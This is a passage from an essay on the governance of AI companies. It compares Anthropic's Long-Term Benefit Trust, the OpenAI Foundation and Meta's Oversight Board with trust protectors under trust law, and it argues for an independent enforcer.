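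The founders' stock, Class F, is a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the trustees do not choose. The public's Class A shares carry the other 49.9 percent, however many Anthropic issues. Class F has no claim on profits, so the founders keep their majority even as they sell or give away their ordinary shares. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake.

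Lichtenberg describes two limits on this power. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. For example, if the founders deadlock over a proposal that Class A holders support by 70 to 30, the Class F votes also divide 70 to 30, which in effect leaves the decision to the Class A holders. The share also disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while Class T has no such expiry.

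Class E stock goes to employees other than the founders. It has no economic rights and votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. It may still be the most important new check on the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them.

How much this weakens the trust depends on the majority each group needs. A popular chief executive could probably win a bare majority of employees' votes during a dispute with the trustees, but if the terms require something like the 85 percent in the older charter, a fairly small number of worried employees could stop him. The company has since rewritten its charter, so the old figure may no longer apply.

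Employees may suit this role because they know more about the models than public investors do, and some of them joined for the company's stated mission. But their managers report to the founders, and many employees would lose money if a delay lowered the share price. It is hard to predict which of these factors would matter more.

Large investors seem to have lost influence. Amazon and Google own about 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic, according to Zinner, but they hold Class N stock, which carries a vote only where the law requires one. One worry about the 2023 failsafe was that a few large investors could combine to remove the trust. Mowshowitz now sees the founders and their staff as the main concern.

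The balance of power will change again when the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have left, although he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. According to the Reuters report, after Class F disappears, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which companies have used to make hostile takeovers harder. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T stock. Even if it passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

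### Delaying a model's release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in three weeks. Early tests suggest it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but the managers think their safeguards are good enough, and most directors agree. The trustees want three more months of testing.

The trustees cannot order a delay, and they may not even receive formal notice of the release, since the known examples of actions that require notice concern transfers of models or shares. If they have heard about the tests, they can ask for the results and try to persuade the directors. If that fails, they can remove the directors they elected and appoint more cautious ones. The new directors could lawfully vote for a delay, because a public benefit corporation's board has to consider the people its products might harm. But they would have to decide for themselves, and might agree with the managers.

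When the trust began in 2023, this plan would have failed immediately because the trustees elected only one of the five directors. The other four could have outvoted that director without changing the trust's terms.

If the trustees had already held the three seats promised in the 2023 plan, their directors could have delayed the release by three votes to two, and the founders and investors on the board could not have vetoed the delay. Stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough could have sued the trustees, but a three-month delay to test for a serious danger seems well within the trust's purpose. The company could also have sued, but the trustees' appointees would have controlled its board. The main threat would have been a supermajority of stockholders, who could have changed the terms to take away the trustees' power over the board and then elected directors willing to release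 the model.

Today the trustees would first need to secure four votes. If the seat that Kreps left is still empty, they would have to fill it, and if that seat is the one that requires extra approval, whoever gives the approval could block the appointment. With only three directors voting their way, the trustees could at best tie the vote. If the old tie-break rule survived the listing, Dario Amodei would then decide whether to release his company's model.

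If the trustees do get four votes, the founders cannot reverse the decision alone. Their 50.1 percent lets them elect the other three directors but not dismiss the trustees' four. Public investors, Amazon and Google cannot reverse the decision either. To overrule the trust, the founders would need to win over the employees and use the power that Mowshowitz describes. Organizing that vote would take time, and the delay would presumably stand in the meantime. The trustees might therefore get much of their three months even if they eventually lost, but they could not keep a model off the market for years if both the founders and the staff objected.

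## How far AI companies' oversight bodies resemble trust protectors

The LTBT's trustees can replace most of Anthropic's directors, and the founders and employees can apparently overrule the trustees. Both powers look like a trust protector's. But Morley and colleagues do not use that word in their account of the trust, and no court seems to have considered whether it fits. The comparison is only an analogy, and the law on protectors suggests five questions for testing it:

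1. Does the body stand outside the people it oversees?
2. Can it remove them?
3. Can it veto their decisions or amend the terms they work under?
4. What duty governs how it uses these powers?
5. Who can go to court to enforce that duty?

A cousin who acts as protector of a family trust usually does well on all five criteria. She is separate from the trustee, can dismiss him, and may be able to block a payment or rewrite a clause. In most places she must use at least some of these powers for the beneficiaries, who can sue her if she doesn't.

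### Anthropic's trustees and the company

A trust protector oversees trustees, whereas the members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are themselves trustees who oversee a company. In law, they hold a single share in trust, and the directors they elect are not trustees.

The trustees are reasonably independent. When it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) described them as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Later trustees in turn owe their places to that original group.

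The trustees' power to remove directors most resembles a protector's power, but it has an exception. One of the trustees' four seats belongs to a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can reject the trustees' choice for that seat. It can also block them from removing the designated director unless they allege misconduct. If the committee does either, the employees decide by a vote. This is presumably the additional approval that Zinner mentions. The trustees therefore need the support of the committee or the employees to be sure of a majority.

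The committee is in much the same position as a protector whose consent the trustees need. In the X Trusts case, the Privy Council left trustees and protectors to look for common ground when they disagreed, whereas Anthropic's employees can break such a deadlock.

The trustees have hardly any vetoes. Just before the listing they could block the conversion of their own share, which gave them more power to protect their position than to stop a model's release. It isn't clear that the board decides on releases, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to it. The board has a safety and risk committee. KSL names its members as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who both hold seats that the trustees fill, so the trustees may have more influence there than their formal powers suggest.

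The duty of Anthropic's trustees is vaguer than a family protector's. Morley and colleagues describe it as a duty to use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. The founders also believed that the company could lead on safety only if it led commercially. A trustee could therefore accept a risky release on the grounds that the revenue serves the mission, or oppose it by appealing to the same mission, and it would be hard to prove a breach of duty in either case.

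The directors' own duty is also hard to enforce. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) describes a July ruling about MPower Financing, another public benefit corporation. Its stockholders claimed that a committee of directors had breached its duties over a financing deal that gave two lenders control. The court dismissed the case because the law protects directors of such companies when their balancing decisions meet certain conditions, such as being informed and disinterested. That protection should help a director who votes for a hasty release as much as one who angers investors by voting to delay a model.

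### The people with power over the trustees

The people who can change or enforce the trust's terms have powers over the trustees similar to those of a trust protector. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, these people are now mainly the founders and employees.

The founders and employees are outside the trust but are part of the relationship it oversees. Two founders sit on the board, one as chief executive, and the employees work for them. The equivalent in a family trust would be letting the trustee and his staff vote to overrule the protector.

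The founders and employees probably owe no duty to the trust's purpose, because they act by voting shares, and stockholders can generally vote in their own interest. A court could in theory still treat them as fiduciaries under Delaware's rule on people who direct or veto trustees. Delaware courts also place some limits on stockholders who control a company, mainly to protect the company and its other stockholders. An employee who votes against the trustees because a delay would lower the value of her shares is probably acting lawfully.

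As directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei have to weigh Anthropic's public benefit purpose. It is much less clear that they have to do so when they vote as members of the company that holds the founders' share.

The argument for a fiduciary duty is stronger for the stockholders who could sue the trustees under the 2023 terms. If a court counted them as enforcers, Delaware's 2025 rule would presume that they were fiduciaries, and they could not properly sue just to get a profitable model released sooner. The original agreement predates this rule, so its drafters had less reason to exclude it, but Anthropic may have changed the wording since.

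Anthropic's founders also resemble a settlor, because the trust protects an aim they chose. A settlor who keeps a way to overrule her trustees has trouble convincing anyone that she has given up control, as the Andersons found with their Cook Islands trust. Anthropic's founders can make that claim more believably than the Andersons could, because they need the employees' support to overrule the trustees. But this is a weaker check than it would be if the employees didn't work for them.

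### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has stronger powers than Anthropic's trustees. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by that parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26 percent of the equity. Stokel-Walker reports that, under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business.

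This control does not depend on the size of its stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points to a Class N share that would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold all its equity. (Anthropic's Class N stock is unrelated.)

The Foundation also has something close to a protector's veto. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally an internal group assesses a model's risks, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can therefore refuse a decision that followed all the rules, much as a protector can on the wide view.

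The Foundation does badly on independence, because most of its directors would be overseeing themselves. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a former LTBT trustee who joined in September 2026. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to add one director who was not on the company's board, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer but cannot vote.

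Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she also said that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The Foundation has outside enforcers, which may be its greatest advantage over the LTBT. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI made its commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plans and had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI prioritizes safety and uses its charitable assets for their intended purpose. An attorney general has many other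 cases and may not notice a hurried release, but has no shares in the company and does not need its permission to investigate.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is more independent than the OpenAI Foundation, but its powers are much narrower. It hears appeals about posts that Meta has removed or left up. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust to pay for the board. The trustees formally appoint the members and can remove them for breaking a code of conduct, but not for their rulings. Meta therefore can't dismiss a member for embarrassing it, but the board will eventually need more funding from Meta.

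The Oversight Board's charter requires Meta to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law, but Meta can reject its advice on general policy. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the Oversight Board could only criticize the change afterwards. The board has ruled on posts made with AI, but it has no say over which models Meta builds or releases, and it cannot remove a Meta director.

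The board is like a trust protector who can veto certain small payments. The trust mainly protects the overseers' pay and tenure, and Anthropic could use a trust in the same way without giving anyone more power over its business.

| | LTBT over Anthropic | Founders and employees over the LTBT | OpenAI Foundation over OpenAI | Oversight Board over Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent? | Mostly | No, the LTBT oversees their company | Two of eleven directors | Mostly |
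| Can remove? | Four of seven directors, with a check on one | Unclear | Every director | No |
| Can veto or amend? | Very little | Can apparently overrule the trust | Its committee can halt releases | Individual posts only |
| Duty | To balance profit, mission and people affected | Probably none to the trust's purpose | To its charitable mission | To apply its charter |
| Who can enforce it? | Anthropic and some stockholders, under the 2023 terms | Probably nobody on the trust's behalf | Attorneys general | No clear outside enforcer |

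### Is the comparison a good one?

The LTBT is most like a protector in that its trustees can replace the people in charge without running the company. Four part-time trustees could not manage a business of Anthropic's size, just as the cousin in a family trust could not manage its investments. But they can choose people who take the mission seriously, and those people know the trustees can dismiss them.

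Both arrangements also preserve a founder's aim after the founder has gone. If Class F expires when enough founders leave, the LTBT will remain in place. The LTBT may be better suited to this role than a family protector is. The Jersey court that removed a protector in 2012 objected that he had put the settlors' wishes ahead of the living beneficiaries. The LTBT is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries with competing interests, and its trustees need only guard the founders' aim.

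But the lack of beneficiaries also weakens the comparison. Fred McEwen could sue when his sister neglected him as trustee. If the LTBT's trustees neglect humanity's long-term benefit, no member of the general public can sue them. Mainly the company and its investors can, and they would have more reason to sue trustees for being too cautious than for being too passive.

Overseers of AI companies also depend heavily on those companies for information. Protectors have a similar problem to some extent, since Missouri only requires trustees to give a protector information on request. But an accountant can usually tell from the records whether money is missing. To judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, Anthropic's trustees need test results, specialists and probably access to the model, and Anthropic can withhold some information from them. Aprill makes a related point that outsiders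 struggle to judge how well these companies are governed because the companies have to disclose so little publicly.

Delay is probably the biggest problem. A protector can often replace a trustee by signing a document. Anthropic's trustees have to find a new director and, for one seat, perhaps wait for an employee vote. Jay Kreps's seat was still empty in late October, more than five months after he gave it up. The company could release a model in a small fraction of that time. A court can sometimes make a trustee repay misspent money, but it can't undo an attack carried out with a model's help.

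Even a quick removal may not last. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, not concern about safety, so the episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. But the power to dismiss a chief executive is much weaker if staff and investors won't accept the dismissal, and the protector of a family trust rarely faces such resistance from a trustee's colleagues.

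Lévesque (2026) is more skeptical. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, she argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all put money before their mission when the two conflict, despite their different legal structures. If she is right, it hardly matters whether their overseers resemble trust protectors. The need to raise huge sums does push all three companies in the same direction. But their structures differ most in who can dismiss directors or halt a release, and those powers matter mainly in a crisis. The companies' ordinary behavior is weak evidence of what the overseers would do in one.

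The comparison seems most useful for showing what each oversight body lacks. Anthropic's trustees have a protector's power over who holds office, but they lack a veto and an independent enforcer. OpenAI's Foundation has both, but too few of its directors are independent of the company.

### An independent protector or enforcer

Some companies owned by purpose trusts already have an independent protector. In September 2022 Yvon Chouinard, founder of the clothing company Patagonia, gave 98 percent of its stock to a nonprofit that fights climate change. The other 2 percent, which carries all the votes, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The University of Manchester's *Profit for the planet* explains that this lets his family keep control of board appointments. The Kenan Institute's *Is Patagonia's Yvon Chouinard a Stakeholder Capitalist or an Altruist?* describes the family and a small group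 as overseeing the trust.

Patagonia's trust also has an independent "Protector" who can monitor and enforce its purpose, according to Fast Company Middle East. Despite the title, this is an enforcer's role. The family can choose the board, but the Protector, who is outside the family, can act if the trust departs from its purpose. The trust can also remove the chief executive if the board fails to deal with abuse.

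Organically Grown Company, an Oregon produce distributor, uses the same title for a different role. A protector committee drawn from groups such as growers and employees helps govern the company's purpose trust, which also has a separate enforcer. An AI company that copied these models would need to specify the powers it was granting, because the word "protector" alone would leave them largely undefined.

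Critics of the LTBT do not seem to have proposed an independent protector for it, so the case for one has to come from trust law. loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the related voting agreement, which would at least let outsiders see what the trustees have promised.

An enforcer could help if the trustees left the board seat empty for a year while the chief executive broke tied votes. The trustees might have a good excuse, such as a candidate who withdrew. But if they were just being slow, Anthropic's managers would have little reason to sue them, and investors might prefer to leave the seat empty. An independent enforcer could ask for an explanation, set a deadline and then go to the Court of Chancery. She could do this without knowing which director would be best or whether any particular model was safe.

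Delaware law already lets the trust's terms name an enforcer. The terms should also require her to monitor the trustees, because otherwise she might be free to wait for complaints, like Michael Ponder in the McLean case. She would need regular reports, a right to see what the trustees see, and a budget that Anthropic couldn't cut after a disagreement. An outside institution or a court could choose her, so that she didn't owe her job to the trustees or the company.

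One objection to adding an enforcer to the LTBT is that somebody then has to watch her. This matters less if she can only sue, because she would have to persuade a judge that the trustees had broken the trust's terms. If she could dismiss the trustees herself, the founders or the government could capture the whole trust by winning her over. An enforcer who can only sue therefore seems a better addition than a protector who can replace the trustees.

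She would do little about speed, since a lawsuit might easily take longer than the three weeks before a release. To act in time, the trustees would need advance notice of major releases and the power to pause one for perhaps 30 days while the board considered it. OpenAI's safety committee already has a stronger power. A short pause could still be expensive, and trustees who used it often would lose the directors' goodwill, but they would no longer have to replace half the board to get another month of testing.

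The founders and employees might also be able to abolish the enforcer's post by changing the trust's terms. To prevent this, the terms would have to require her consent to any change that affected her role. The founders and employees would probably have to agree to this limit on their power. Delaware's 2025 rules give enforcers a say in some amendments, but a trust can opt out.
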